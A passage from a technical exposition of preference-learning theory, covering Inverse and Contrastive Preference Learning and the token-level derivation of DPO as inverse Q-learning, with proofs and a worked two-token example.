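Hejna and Sadigh started from a multi-step problem. Their data are pairs of short segments of robot behaviour, often 50 or 100 steps long, and the two segments in a pair may start in different states. They assume the Bradley-Terry model and score each segment by the sum of its rewards. They compute each reward from the Q-function with the inverse Bellman operator, which subtracts the discounted value of the next state from Q, instead of using a reward network. Substituting these rewards into the preference loss lets them train the Q-function directly on human choices.

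The substitution alone doesn't give a good policy, for two reasons. First, the operator yields a reward for any fixed policy, so a Q-function can fit the preferences even if its policy is poor. The algorithm therefore needs value estimates from an off-policy reinforcement learning method that moves towards the optimal policy. Second, adding a constant to every reward changes Q but not which of two equally long segments is preferred, so the Q-values can grow without limit. Hejna and Sadigh prevent this by penalising the squared implicit reward. When they removed the penalty, the score on a simulated hopping task dropped from about 74 to 10.

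Inverse Preference Learning (IPL) has no reward network but keeps a value function, repeated value updates and a step that extracts a policy from Q and V. Its one-to-one map between rewards and Q-functions assumes a discount factor below 1. The convergence theorem also assumes that the regularised loss has a unique minimum and that the underlying reinforcement learning method converges. On six of eight datasets with human preferences, IPL did about as well as the researchers' own reward-model baseline or better. It also varied less between runs and used about 20 per cent fewer parameters. The researchers report that training could be less stable than with a fixed reward, because the implicit reward and the policy both change during training.

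An appendix to Hejna and Sadigh's paper derives DPO as a special case of IPL. A bandit has no next state, so the operator subtracts nothing and reduces to Q = r. Substituting the optimal policy under a KL penalty then gives the DPO loss, because the normalising term cancels between responses to the same prompt. Hejna and Sadigh conclude that IPL is more general than DPO. This is correct for the framework, but the value function disappears in the special case only because the episode has one step. The paper doesn't give a similarly simple loss for a sequence of tokens.

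### Contrastive Preference Learning and regret

Five months later, in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) changed the assumption about what people judge and so found a loss for sequences that needs no value function.

Suppose that a robot earns 1 point for reaching a goal and nothing otherwise. Two segments that both fall short have the same return, even if the robot moves towards the goal in one and away from it in the other. A model based on return predicts that people choose between them at random. *Contrastive Preference Learning* instead assumes that people judge regret, which is how much the agent loses by not acting optimally:

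regret of a segment = Σ_t γ^t [ V*(s_t) − Q*(s_t, a_t) ]

Each term is the negative of an optimal advantage. Moving away from the goal is now penalised immediately, because it lowers what the agent can still achieve. A segment also gets no credit for starting in a favourable state.

The regret model comes from *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), which gives two arguments for it. With unlimited preferences over all pairs of segments, the model identifies a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one. On a dataset of human choices, it also described the preferences better than the return-based model and led to better-aligned policies.

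The regret model removes the need for a value function because, in maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, the optimal advantage equals β log π*(a | s). The difference in regret between two segments then depends only on the policy, and the loss becomes

L_CPL = −E[ log σ( Σ_t γ^t β log π(a_t⁺ | s_t⁺) − Σ_t γ^t β log π(a_t⁻ | s_t⁻) ) ]

where plus marks the preferred segment and minus the rejected one. Replacing the entropy bonus with a KL penalty turns each log π into log(π/π_ref). For complete responses and γ = 1, this is the DPO loss.

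Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL) allows random transitions and segments that start in different states. The regret model already subtracts the value of each state, so no values have to cancel. CPL also avoids the shift problem that required a penalty in IPL, because adding a constant to the log-probability of every action would mean the probabilities no longer sum to one. Hejna and colleagues prove that CPL recovers the optimal policy, given unlimited preferences that follow the regret model and a sufficiently flexible policy.

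Real datasets don't meet the first condition. With finite data the loss is not strictly convex, so many policies can fit the data equally well, including some that put a high probability on actions absent from it. The researchers therefore also give versions with conservative regularisers. In MetaWorld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, CPL learned from camera images and matched earlier reinforcement learning methods while running 1.6 times faster with a quarter of the parameters. With denser preference data it surpassed them on five of six tasks. Control researchers still build on CPL, for example in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025).

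The choice between regret and return matters for fragments of behaviour and for pairs with different starting points, but not for the data that DPO normally uses. By the path equation, the advantages along a complete response, measured without the reference term, add up to its return minus the value of the prompt. Two responses to the same prompt share that value, so both models predict the same preference. DPO therefore doesn't depend on the psychological claim behind CPL.

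### An extension to deterministic decision processes

In *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (March 2024), Nika, Mandal and colleagues treat problems with many steps differently. They keep the preference model based on return and assume deterministic transitions, but penalise a different divergence, one between occupancy measures. The occupancy d(s, a) is the discounted share of time that a policy spends taking action a in state s.

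They maximise reward minus β KL(d ‖ d_ref), subject to the constraint that the flow into each state matches the flow out of it. A Lagrange multiplier α(s) enforces this constraint for each state, and at the optimum

r(s, a) = β log( d*(s, a) / d_ref(s, a) ) + β + γα(s′) − α(s)

The last two terms have the form of potential-based shaping. Along a trajectory they telescope to −α(s_0), which cancels when both trajectories start in the same state. The constant β cancels too, because trajectories in this model never end. What remains is a loss like that of DPO:

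L = −E[ log σ( β Σ_t γ^t [ log( d(s_t^w, a_t^w) / d_ref(s_t^w, a_t^w) ) − log( d(s_t^l, a_t^l) / d_ref(s_t^l, a_t^l) ) ] ) ]

The cancellation is the important step because it removes the values of intermediate states from a loss based on return. But the result is harder to use than DPO. A function that minimises this loss may not be the occupancy measure of any policy, so the search must be limited to functions that satisfy the flow constraints. The reference occupancies are generally hard to compute, and Nika and colleagues suggest treating the contribution of these occupancies as a hyperparameter. Their guarantees also require occupancies of a particular log-linear form, and the paper contains no experiments.

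In text generation, only one sequence of tokens leads from a prompt to a given text, so the ratio of occupancies at a token is the product of the policy-to-reference ratios of all tokens up to that point. If a finished response stays in its final state forever, the sums in the loss reduce to the discounted log-ratios of the tokens, multiplied by β/(1 − γ). The formula then resembles DPO with less weight on later tokens. However, RLHF normally uses no discounting (γ = 1), which makes the multiplier infinite.

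Nika and colleagues extended DPO mainly to compare it with RLHF statistically. In their analysis, RLHF's error depends on the number of parameters in the reward function, while DPO's depends on the number in the policy. They expect this to favour RLHF in sequential problems where a simple reward still requires a complicated policy.

### What remains unexplained about individual tokens

The DPO loss contains a number for every token, because log-probabilities add up:

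β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) = Σ_t β log( π(y_t | s_t) / π_ref(y_t | s_t) )

In the 2023 derivation, the left side is the reward of the response up to a function of the prompt, but the separate terms on the right have no defined meaning. Suppose a response of three tokens has terms of 0.5, −0.4 and 0.2, which add up to an implicit reward of 0.3. The second token could be a mistake or a harmless choice of words that training happened to make less likely, and the derivation gives no way to tell which.

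In the DPO gradient, if two responses begin with the same tokens, the updates for those tokens cancel exactly, because each token is pushed up and down equally in the same state. After the responses diverge, every token of the preferred response receives the same positive weight, and every token of the rejected response receives the same negative weight. If a response is rejected for one wrong digit in an otherwise sound calculation, all its later steps are therefore pushed down as hard as the digit. The bandit derivation doesn't predict that a trained model will single out the digit. If a model does, the reason must be how the network generalises across many pairs.

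The derivation determines the right probability for each token, because the chain rule converts the optimal distribution over responses into next-token distributions. But it defines rewards only for complete responses, so it provides no score for comparing two unfinished responses during a search. It also doesn't cover rewards that arrive partway through a response, or conversations in which the user replies between the model's actions.

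## The 2024 derivation of DPO, with each token as an action

*From r to Q*, which Rafailov and colleagues published in April 2024 and revised that August, gives a meaning to each token's term in the DPO loss. The derivation starts from rewards for single tokens and arrives at the same loss. A token's Q-value is not simply its reward, so linking rewards to the policy requires the Bellman equation.

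### Preferences over sums of token rewards

Let s_0 be the prompt, a_t the token chosen at step t, and s_{t+1} the text s_t with a_t appended. A response of T tokens consists of a_0 to a_{T−1}, where a_{T−1} is the end token, and s_T is the finished text. Each token has a reward r(s_t, a_t), which may be zero, and there is no reward after the end token.

A person compares a preferred response of N tokens with a rejected one of M tokens. The Bradley-Terry model now uses the two returns:

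P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ( Σ_t r(s_t^w, a_t^w) − Σ_t r(s_t^l, a_t^l) )

Here t runs from 0 to N − 1 in the first sum and from 0 to M − 1 in the second. If only the end token has a reward, the model is the same as the 2023 preference model. Because N and M may differ, a fixed bonus for every token would favour longer responses.

To turn this formula into a training loss, one has to replace the unknown rewards with quantities that a language model computes.

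### Solving the Bellman equation for the reward

With a KL penalty, the soft Bellman equation is

Q*(s_t, a_t) = r(s_t, a_t) + β log π_ref(a_t | s_t) + V*(s_{t+1})

where V* is zero for a finished text. Rafailov and colleagues solve it for the reward, as Garg and colleagues had done for imitation learning:

r(s_t, a_t) = Q*(s_t, a_t) − β log π_ref(a_t | s_t) − V*(s_{t+1})

Adding this up over a response gives

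Σ_t r(s_t, a_t) = Σ_t [ Q*(s_t, a_t) − β log π_ref(a_t | s_t) − V*(s_{t+1}) ]

The next step regroups the values. The term for a_0 subtracts V*(s_1), which is the value of the state where the policy chooses a_1, so V*(s_1) can move next to Q*(s_1, a_1). In the same way V*(s_2) moves next to Q*(s_2, a_2), and so on. The last value, V*(s_T), is zero. Only Q*(s_0, a_0) still lacks a partner, and adding and subtracting V*(s_0) provides one:

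Σ_t r(s_t, a_t) = V*(s_0) + Σ_t [ Q*(s_t, a_t) − V*(s_t) − β log π_ref(a_t | s_t) ]

The optimal policy is the softmax of Q*/β, so Q*(s_t, a_t) − V*(s_t) equals β log π*(a_t | s_t). Substituting this removes the Q-function:

Σ_t r(s_t, a_t) = V*(s_0) + Σ_t β log( π*(a_t | s_t) / π_ref(a_t | s_t) )

The return of a response is therefore the value of the prompt plus the sum of the token log-ratios. This is the path equation of path consistency learning with a KL penalty. Rafailov and colleagues substitute it into a preference model whose rewards are unknown.

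### From returns to the loss

Both responses start from the same prompt, so V*(s_0) appears in both returns and cancels, just as the same quantity, written β log Z(x), did in 2023. What remains is

P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ( Σ_t β log( π*(a_t^w | s_t^w) / π_ref(a_t^w | s_t^w) ) − Σ_t β log( π*(a_t^l | s_t^l) / π_ref(a_t^l | s_t^l) ) )

Putting the trained policy π in place of π* and maximising the likelihood of the recorded preferences gives the loss:

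L = −E[ log σ( Σ_t β log( π(a_t^w | s_t^w) / π_ref(a_t^w | s_t^w) ) − Σ_t β log( π(a_t^l | s_t^l) / π_ref(a_t^l | s_t^l) ) ) ]

Since the log-probabilities of the tokens sum to the log-probability of the whole response, this loss has the same value and gradient as the 2023 loss for every pair. Developers who already run DPO don't need to change their code.

The values of the intermediate texts cancel, whatever they are, so the method needs neither the value network nor the repeated value updates of Inverse Preference Learning.

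The 2024 paper contains several slips, none of which affects the result. Its final loss has π* where it should have the trained policy. Its summary of the bandit derivation omits 1/β from the exponent and subtracts Z(x) where it should add β log Z(x). It also numbers the steps from 0 in some formulas and from 1 in others.

*2D-DPO* (2024) repeats the derivation with a β_t that varies along the response, so that some tokens count for more than others. The values still cancel, because Q* − V* equals β_t log π* at every step. But in the proof β_t can depend on both the state and the chosen token, and the softmax formula holds only if all tokens in a given state share the same β. The method weights each segment of a response by a quality score that depends on the segment's tokens, so the proof doesn't strictly cover it.

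### The value of an unfinished response

The soft value V* has an explicit formula when the whole reward R comes at the end. A backward induction in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) leads to

V*(s) = β log E[ exp(R/β) | s ]

where the average runs over the ways in which the reference policy might complete the text s. (In that paper, the policy that sampled the training data serves as the reference.) For a text that lacks only its last token, the formula is the log-sum-exp with the reference probabilities written as an average. For a shorter text, the Bellman equation averages over the next token, and an average of averages is the average over all completions.

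When β is very large, this number approaches the average reward that the reference policy would earn from s, and when β is very small, it approaches the highest reward that any completion could earn. For values of β in between, it lies between the two.

Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, reach the same recursion without starting from reinforcement learning. They begin with a distribution that gives each complete response a probability proportional to exp(R), with β set to 1. Summing these probabilities over the last token gives the probability of the text before it. Dividing the probability of the complete response by this sum gives the conditional probability of the last token. Repeating both steps back to the prompt gives a next-token distribution at each position, and the normalising terms satisfy the soft Bellman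 equation. An appendix adds the reference policy by counting log π_ref as part of the reward.

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) gives an equivalent recursion for DPO's optimal policy. The token-level derivation therefore does not change the target of training, but it defines the rewards and values within a response.

### Lemma 1, a one-to-one map between rewards and Q-functions

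The derivation assumed that an optimal Q-function exists and that the Bellman equation determines it uniquely, which Lemma 1 of the 2024 paper establishes. For a fixed β, maximum length, and reference policy that gives every permitted token a positive probability, every token reward has exactly one optimal soft Q-function, and every function of states and tokens is the optimal soft Q-function of exactly one token reward.

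To get from the reward to the Q-function, start at the end of the text. If a_t is the end token, the next value is zero and the Bellman equation becomes

Q*(s_t, a_t) = r(s_t, a_t) + β log π_ref(a_t | s_t)

which contains no unknown on the right. In the longest permitted texts the end token is the only choice, so this equation gives all their Q-values, and the log-sum-exp gives their soft values. Now take the texts that are one token shorter. Each token leads either to the end or to a text whose value the previous step has supplied, so again the Bellman equation gives exactly one Q-value. Continuing in this way, one token at a time, fixes Q* for every text back to the prompt.

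For the other direction, take any function Q. Its log-sum-exp gives V, and the inverted equation gives a reward:

r(s_t, a_t) = Q(s_t, a_t) − β log π_ref(a_t | s_t) − V(s_{t+1})

Q satisfies the Bellman equation for this reward by construction. The first half of the proof showed that the equation has only one solution, so Q must be the optimal Q-function. No other reward can have the same Q-function, because the subtraction has only one result. ∎

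Rafailov and colleagues argue by contradiction. They suppose that two different rewards share a Q-function and consider a point where the rewards differ but all later rewards agree. The value of the next state is then the same under both rewards, so the Q-values must differ, which contradicts the assumption. Their appendix leaves β log π_ref out of these Q-values, but this doesn't affect the argument because the term is the same for both rewards. The appendix also states the lemma "for a fixed policy", but that condition belongs to the lemma of Garg and colleagues. Here the Q-function is optimal, and the optimal policy it goes with changes when the reward does.

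The induction requires that no state recur. If a text could lead back to itself, its value would depend on itself, and the backward pass could not compute it. In text generation, every step makes the text longer, so no state recurs. The proof therefore needs no discount factor, and the recursion is, as Blondel and colleagues put it, an explicit formula for the solution. The token-level MDP is also a tree, because only one sequence of tokens leads from the prompt to a given text. The induction also requires a maximum length, because if a text could grow forever, there would be no final state to start from. Blondel and colleagues impose this limit by forcing the end token at the last permitted position.

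The map between rewards and Q-functions is one-to-one, but it is much harder to compute in one direction than the other. With a vocabulary of size K, Blondel and colleagues estimate that computing the rewards of a T-token response from the Q-function takes about K × T operations, because it needs one log-sum-exp over the vocabulary for each token, and these can all run in parallel. Computing the Q-function from the rewards takes about K^T operations, because it involves every possible continuation. DPO needs only the first direction, and because the values cancel in its loss, it doesn't have to do even that calculation.

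### Any language model is optimal for some reward

A language model's logits assign a number to every token in every state. By Lemma 1, any such assignment is the optimal soft Q-function of some reward. This is the claim in the 2024 paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Q-Function". Rafailov and colleagues set Q* equal to the logits and sample with temperature β, dividing the logits by β before the softmax. DPO as normally implemented computes π at temperature 1, so Q* corresponds to β times the logits. With β at 0.1, a gap of 10 between two logits is then a gap of 1 in Q*.

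The claim holds even for a network with random weights, which is optimal for a reward that nobody would want, and for the reference model, which is optimal for a reward of zero on every token. Lemma 1 therefore shows what logits can represent, but it gives no evidence that a particular network has learned to predict anything about the future. Rafailov and colleagues note that the implied reward may not be smooth or well-behaved. Whether it resembles human judgement depends on the preference training.

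Later work makes a stronger claim about models trained only to predict the next token. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a proof that the logits of such a model are the optimal Q-function for a specific inverse reinforcement learning objective, and that the inverse soft Bellman operator recovers an "endogenous" reward from this Q-function. The proof gets its stronger conclusion by assuming that the training texts are near-optimal demonstrations by an expert, which may not be true of a large collection of ordinary text.

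The right Q-function is also hard to learn in practice. Blondel and colleagues point out that the logits have to account for both a token's immediate reward and the value of all its continuations, but the network computes them from only the text so far. A separate reward model can use the finished response. They also show that, with β set to 1, if every logit is within ε of the correct Q-value, the KL divergence between the model's responses and the optimal ones is at most 2Tε, where T is the maximum response length in tokens. For responses of up to 500 tokens, an error of 0.01 allows a divergence of up to 10, so small errors at single tokens can add up over a long response.

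### Theorem 1, on which rewards the log-ratios can express

DPO's token rewards always have the form β log(π/π_ref), so DPO uses only some of the rewards that Lemma 1 covers. Theorem 1 shows that this restriction doesn't limit the preferences DPO can fit.

The theorem groups rewards into classes. The 2024 paper calls two token rewards equivalent if they differ by potential-based shaping:

r′(s_t, a_t) = r(s_t, a_t) + Φ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)

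The potential Φ must be zero for every finished text. The paper's definition omits this condition, but the theorem includes it as a zero terminal value. Without it, any two token rewards would be equivalent. Only one sequence of tokens leads to each text, so Φ could start at zero at the prompt and accumulate the differences between the two rewards along each path.

**Theorem 1.** For any β > 0 and any reference policy with positive probabilities, every class of equivalent token rewards contains a reward of the form β log(π/π_ref).

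To prove it, take any reward r in the class. Lemma 1 supplies its optimal Q-function, which gives V* and the optimal policy π*. At each step, β log π*(a_t | s_t) equals Q*(s_t, a_t) − V*(s_t). Replacing Q* with the right side of the Bellman equation and moving the reference term to the left gives

β log( π*(a_t | s_t) / π_ref(a_t | s_t) ) = r(s_t, a_t) + V*(s_{t+1}) − V*(s_t)

V* depends only on the state and is zero for finished texts, so it qualifies as a potential. The right side is thus r plus a shaping term, and the log-ratio on the left belongs to the same class as r. ∎

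Equivalent rewards also predict the same preferences, because shaping changes the return of every response to a prompt by the same amount, −Φ(s_0).

The converse is also true. If two token rewards predict the same preferences between all complete responses, their returns differ by a constant f for each prompt. If Φ starts at Φ(s_0) = −f and the difference between the rewards is added at each token, Φ reaches −f + f = 0 at the end of every response, so the two rewards are equivalent. The classes in Theorem 1 therefore contain exactly those token rewards that comparisons of complete responses cannot distinguish. One member of each class places the entire return on the end token, while others spread it over the response.

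Each class also has only one member of the log-ratio form. Suppose the policies π and π′ both gave such a member of the same class. Then π′(a_t | s_t) would equal π(a_t | s_t) exp( (Φ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t))/β ). Because the probabilities in π′ sum to one, exp(Φ(s_t)/β) must equal the average of exp(Φ(s_{t+1})/β) over next tokens sampled from π. Φ is zero for finished texts, so working backwards shows that it is zero everywhere and the two policies are the same.

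These classes are much larger than those of the 2023 theorem, in which rewards in the same class differ only by a function of the prompt. But adding up the token rewards gives a one-to-one correspondence between the two sets of classes.

### What a token's log-ratio measures

The equation in the proof of Theorem 1 relates a token's implicit reward to its true reward. If the true reward is zero, the token's log-ratio is the change in soft value it causes. A first step that makes a correct solution more likely therefore has a positive log-ratio, even though it earns no true reward at that point. A token can also earn a large true reward and have a log-ratio near zero, if the value of the preceding text already included that reward.

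Rafailov and colleagues call this log-ratio the optimal advantage, which is correct if Q* excludes the reference term. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* uses that convention, writing the policy as π_ref multiplied by an exponential of value differences. In Rafailov and colleagues' Bellman equation, however, Q* includes β log π_ref, so Q* − V* is β log π* rather than the log-ratio. The convention also affects the claim that logits are Q-values. If Q* excludes the reference term, the trained model's logits are informative about reward only when compared with the reference model's.

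Rafailov and colleagues conclude that DPO can learn the optimal policy for any token reward, provided the compared responses are complete and share a prompt. The theorem supports this for unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible policy, but it doesn't guarantee accurate advantages after training on a finite dataset. The log-ratios match the original token rewards only up to shaping, so DPO may not recover those rewards themselves. The researchers say that the training data determine how close the learned advantage comes to the true one, and leave open whether DPO works better than methods that first estimate a reward and then improve a policy.

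### Shifting the logits

Each reward has its own Q-function (Lemma 1), but a class of rewards shares one policy (Theorem 1). Both can be true because a policy contains less information than a Q-function.

Adding a constant c to all the logits in a single state s leaves the policy unchanged but raises V*(s) and every Q-value in that state by βc. The implied rewards therefore change by potential-based shaping with Φ(s) = −βc. If s is the prompt, no earlier token's reward offsets the change, so every response to that prompt gains βc and the preferences stay the same.

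Rewards therefore correspond to Q-functions, and classes of rewards correspond to policies. Picking one reward from a class requires an extra rule. For IQ-Learn, *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) suggests using an "anchor" action with a known reward.

DPO uses log-probabilities in place of raw logits. The exponentials of log-probabilities sum to one, so setting Q = β log π makes the soft value of every unfinished text zero. The inverted Bellman equation then gives the reward as β log π − β log π_ref.

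The DPO loss depends only on token probabilities, so it does not constrain shifts that add the same constant to every logit at a given state. The log-sum-exp of a trained model's logits halfway through a response therefore does not estimate how good that half is. Estimating that requires a further assumption about when rewards arrive. If the whole reward comes with the end token, each earlier log-ratio is a difference between successive values, and the log-ratios from the prompt to s_t sum to V*(s_t) − V*(s_0).

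### The assumptions

Rafailov and colleagues state some of their conditions in the definition of the MDP and refer to others as "mild assumptions". The derivation and the two proofs use the following:

| Assumption | Where it enters | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Both responses answer the same prompt | V*(s_0) cancels | The loss contains the difference between two unknown prompt values |
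| Both responses run to the end token | The last state in each sum is a finished text | The loss contains the unknown value of each truncated text |
| Finished texts have a value of zero | V*(s_T) vanishes | Values that differ between finished texts act as additional rewards |
| Transitions are deterministic | The Bellman equation contains the value of one known next text | It contains an average over possible next states |
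| There is no discounting | Each intermediate value cancels completely | Later log-ratios get smaller weights if preferences follow discounted returns; otherwise some values remain |
| Preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, applied to returns | A difference in return becomes a probability | The log-ratios may still fit the labels but no longer measure differences in return |
| The reference policy gives every permitted token a positive probability | The log-ratios are finite | The optimal policy can never use the excluded tokens |
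| Responses have a maximum length | The backward induction has a starting point | Lemma 1 needs a different proof |

Ordinary preference data for single answers meet the conditions on prompts, transitions and length almost automatically. The Bradley-Terry assumption is about how people choose between responses, and the bandit derivation relies on it equally. As in path consistency learning, no condition restricts who wrote the responses.

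### Inverse Q-learning without bootstrapping

Ordinary Q-learning starts from known rewards. It adjusts the current estimate Q(s_t, a_t) towards a target, which is the observed reward plus the highest estimated Q-value in the next state. This is called bootstrapping, because the target contains an estimate that the algorithm is still learning. *Q-SFT* (2024), which proposes an alternative for language models, describes the usual safeguard of computing the next Q-values with a target network, a slow-moving copy of the network. It also describes a drawback, which is that developers often have to add new output layers with freshly initialised weights to a pretrained model.

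DPO learns from preferences and is given no rewards. The model's logits define a Q-function, and the inverted Bellman equation turns it into a reward for each token. Training adjusts the logits until these rewards, summed over each response, predict which response people preferred. In this sense DPO is inverse Q-learning. It uses no maximum over next tokens, no target network and no estimate of a later value. The training signal for every token comes directly from comparing the two finished responses.

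The abstract of the 2024 paper describes DPO as an inverse Q-learning algorithm that "satisfies the Bellman equation". DPO satisfies it throughout training, even before the first update, because the implied reward is whatever makes the equation hold. In ordinary Q-learning the reward is given, so the two sides of the equation can differ, and the size of the difference measures how far the Q-function is from a solution. DPO has no such error, so the only check on its Q-function is how well it predicts preferences between complete responses. Each update changes both the implied reward and the policy that is optimal for it, so, as Rafailov and colleagues note, there is no reason to expect the implied values to rise steadily during training.

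Inverse Q-learning can still depend on the values of later states. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) applies it to demonstrations and writes the objective as ordinary next-token training plus a temporal-difference term, which links the values of successive states. The term arises because IQ-Learn penalises the size of each individual reward, and this penalty depends on the intermediate values. The DPO loss depends on token rewards only through their sum, in which those values cancel.

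### Diffusion models

An appendix to the 2024 paper extends Lemma 1 to diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise over a fixed number of steps. The state is the prompt, the current noisy image and the number of steps left, and the action is the next, less noisy image. (The paper's formula for the action has the wrong index, which gives a noisier image.) The choice of the next image is random, but the transition is deterministic, since the chosen image becomes part of the next state. The step counter ensures no state recurs, so the backward induction works as it does for text, with an integral over images in place of the sum over tokens, provided the integral is finite. Rafailov and colleagues use this to reinterpret Diffusion-DPO, a 2023 method that approximates the intermediate images of a preferred or rejected picture. In their view, its two approximation schemes are valid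 ways to generate training data from a policy other than the current one. They also outline a joint loss for a language model that rewrites prompts and an image generator that draws them.

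## A worked example in both formulations

A language model with two tokens, a and b, and responses of exactly two tokens is small enough to solve by hand under both derivations. The reference policy gives each token a probability of 1/2 at every step, so the four possible responses are equally likely. β is 1. The reward arrives with the last token and is ln 4 for aa, ln 2 for ab, and 0 for ba and bb. These rewards keep the arithmetic simple because their exponentials are 4, 2, 1 and 1.

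### The whole response as one action

The bandit solution multiplies each reference probability by the exponential of the reward and divides by the total:

Z = ¼ (4 + 2 + 1 + 1) = 2

The optimal probabilities are therefore 1/2 for aa, 1/4 for ab, and 1/8 each for ba and bb. This policy's average reward is 0.866 and its KL penalty is 0.173. The difference is 0.693, which equals ln Z.

Any other policy π has a value lower than this by β KL(π ‖ π*), as *Soft Policy Optimization* (2025) also notes. The reference policy has no KL penalty, and its value is 0.520, which is 0.693 minus its divergence of 0.173 from the optimal policy.

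### One token at a time

The token-level solution starts at the end and works backwards. Each Q-value includes ln ½ from the reference policy.

- **After a:** another a has a Q-value of ln 4 + ln ½ = ln 2, and b has ln 2 + ln ½ = 0. The soft value is V*(a) = ln(2 + 1) = ln 3, and the policy picks a with probability 2/3.
- **After b:** both tokens have a Q-value of ln ½. The soft value is V*(b) = ln(½ + ½) = 0, and each token has probability 1/2.
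- **At the start:** the first token earns nothing itself, so a has a Q-value of ln ½ + ln 3 = ln 1.5 and b has ln ½. The soft value is V*(start) = ln(1.5 + 0.5) = ln 2, and the policy picks a with probability 3/4.

V*(start) equals ln Z, and multiplying the token probabilities gives the bandit solution. Dividing each token's probability by 1/2 and taking the logarithm gives its implicit reward:

| Response | Final reward | Optimal probability | Token implicit rewards | Their sum |
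|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa | ln 4 | 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2 | ln 1.5, then ln 4/3 | ln 2 |
| ab | ln 2 | 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/4 | ln 1.5, then ln 2/3 | 0 |
| ba | 0 | 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8 | ln 1/2, then 0 | −ln 2 |
| bb | 0 | 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8 | ln 1/2, then 0 | −ln 2 |

Every sum is the final reward minus ln 2, the value of the prompt, so the differences between responses and the preference probabilities stay the same. Both sets of numbers give a probability of 2/3 that people prefer aa to ab and 4/5 that they prefer aa to ba.

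The token b in ab has a reward of 0.69, but the soft value after the first a is 1.10. The implicit reward of b is the difference, 0.69 − 1.10 = −0.41.

The match with the bandit solution requires soft values. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* notes that a token-level step based on ordinary advantages generally has a different target. Under the reference policy, the ordinary value after a is the average of ln 4 and ln 2, which is 1.04, compared with the soft value of 1.10. A single improvement step with ordinary values puts the probability of a as the first token at 0.739 instead of 0.75, and the probability of aa at 0.493 instead of 0.5. A second step reaches the exact optimum if it uses values recomputed for the improved policy and includes the KL penalty against the original reference in them. The first step already gives the second tokens their optimal probabilities, so the recomputed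 value after a is ln 3.

### The value of a prefix as an average over continuations

The token-level solution also follows directly from the bandit solution. For an unfinished text s, let Z(s) be the average of exp(R/β) over the ways in which the reference policy might complete it, where R is the final reward. For a finished text, Z(s) is simply exp(R/β), and for the prompt it is the familiar Z(x). Adding up the optimal probabilities of all responses that begin with s gives

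π*(s | x) = π_ref(s | x) Z(s) / Z(x)

Write sa for the text s with token a appended. Dividing the probability of sa by the probability of s gives the next-token policy:

π*(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) Z(sa) / Z(s)

*Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) derives this formula and writes it as a correction of log Z(sa) added to the reference model's logit for each token a. In the example, the two reference logits at the start are equal and the corrections are ln 3 and 0, so the odds of a against b are three to one.

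When the reward comes only at the end, the soft value has the closed form V*(s) = β log Z(s). After a, the exponentials of the two possible rewards are 4 and 2, their average is 3, and the value is ln 3. The token-level solution is thus the bandit solution marginalised, or summed, over all possible continuations. *From Credit Assignment to Entropy Regularization* (2018) had already used this approach for sequence prediction, deriving a recursion for the token scores by requiring a token-level distribution to reproduce a given distribution over whole sequences.

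Blondel and colleagues tested the correspondence on synthetic language models small enough to sum exactly over all responses. They trained one network to score whole sequences and another to predict next tokens. Both reached the same minimum loss, even though the sequence scorer could read the text in both directions and the next-token model saw only earlier tokens. The soft Bellman recursion converted the sequence scores into next-token logits.

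The closed form depends on deterministic transitions. For this case, *PITA* (2025) expresses soft values through completions sampled from the reference policy. If a coin flip instead of the policy chose the second token, the value after a would be the plain average, 1.04, because no policy could make the better outcome more likely. The formula would still give 1.10, overrating a as the first token.

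Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, prove a related identity for the implicit rewards themselves. The summed log-ratios of a prefix equal β log of the reference average of exp(r̂/β), where r̂ is the implicit reward of the complete response. For the prefix a, the two possible values of r̂ are ln 2 and 0, so the average is (2 + 1)/2 and the result is ln 1.5, as in the table. (Their formula for the reward of a single step mistakenly adds the previous step's log-ratio.)

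The identity holds for any two language models that give every token a positive probability, whatever loss trained them. Yuan and colleagues therefore regard it as more general than the result for DPO. But like Lemma 1, the identity doesn't show whether the scores are accurate. Yuan and colleagues argue that the scores may be better than labels from sampled completions, because they lie between the average outcome, which can be too low if the sampling model is weak, and the best outcome, which is too high. In the example, the average is 0.35, the score is 0.41 and the best outcome is 0.69. The score could still be less accurate than one of the two estimates it lies between.

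### One loss and one gradient

The example also makes the training loss easy to write out. Let u be the logit of a minus the logit of b at the start, v the same difference after a, and w the same difference after b. The reference probabilities are all equal and cancel. The DPO loss for a pair is −ln σ(m), where the margin m is the difference between the two log-probabilities:

- aa against ab: m = v
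- ba against bb: m = w
- aa against ba: m = u + ln σ(v) − ln σ(w)

Computing m from whole-response probabilities or from sums over tokens gives the same function of u, v and w, so the gradient is the same too. At the start of training, all three are zero and every pair has a loss of ln 2. If someone prefers aa to ba, the derivatives of the loss with respect to u, v and w are −0.5, −0.25 and +0.25. Gradient descent therefore makes the token a more likely as the first token and after a, and less likely after b.

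The last change happens because the whole response ba lost, but it is a mistake, since the optimal policy is indifferent after b. When aa beats bb, the update to w has the opposite sign, so the two errors cancel if both comparisons are equally common. With few comparisons, they may not cancel. The update is the same in both derivations.

With unlimited comparisons, the preference probabilities determine all three numbers. A rate of 2/3 for aa over ab requires v = ln 2, and a rate of 1/2 for ba over bb requires w = 0. A rate of 4/5 for aa over ba requires m = ln 4, which gives u = ln 3 and a probability of 3/4 for the first a. Comparisons of complete responses therefore determine the optimal probability of the first token, even though nobody has judged that token on its own.

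### Other token rewards with the same preferences

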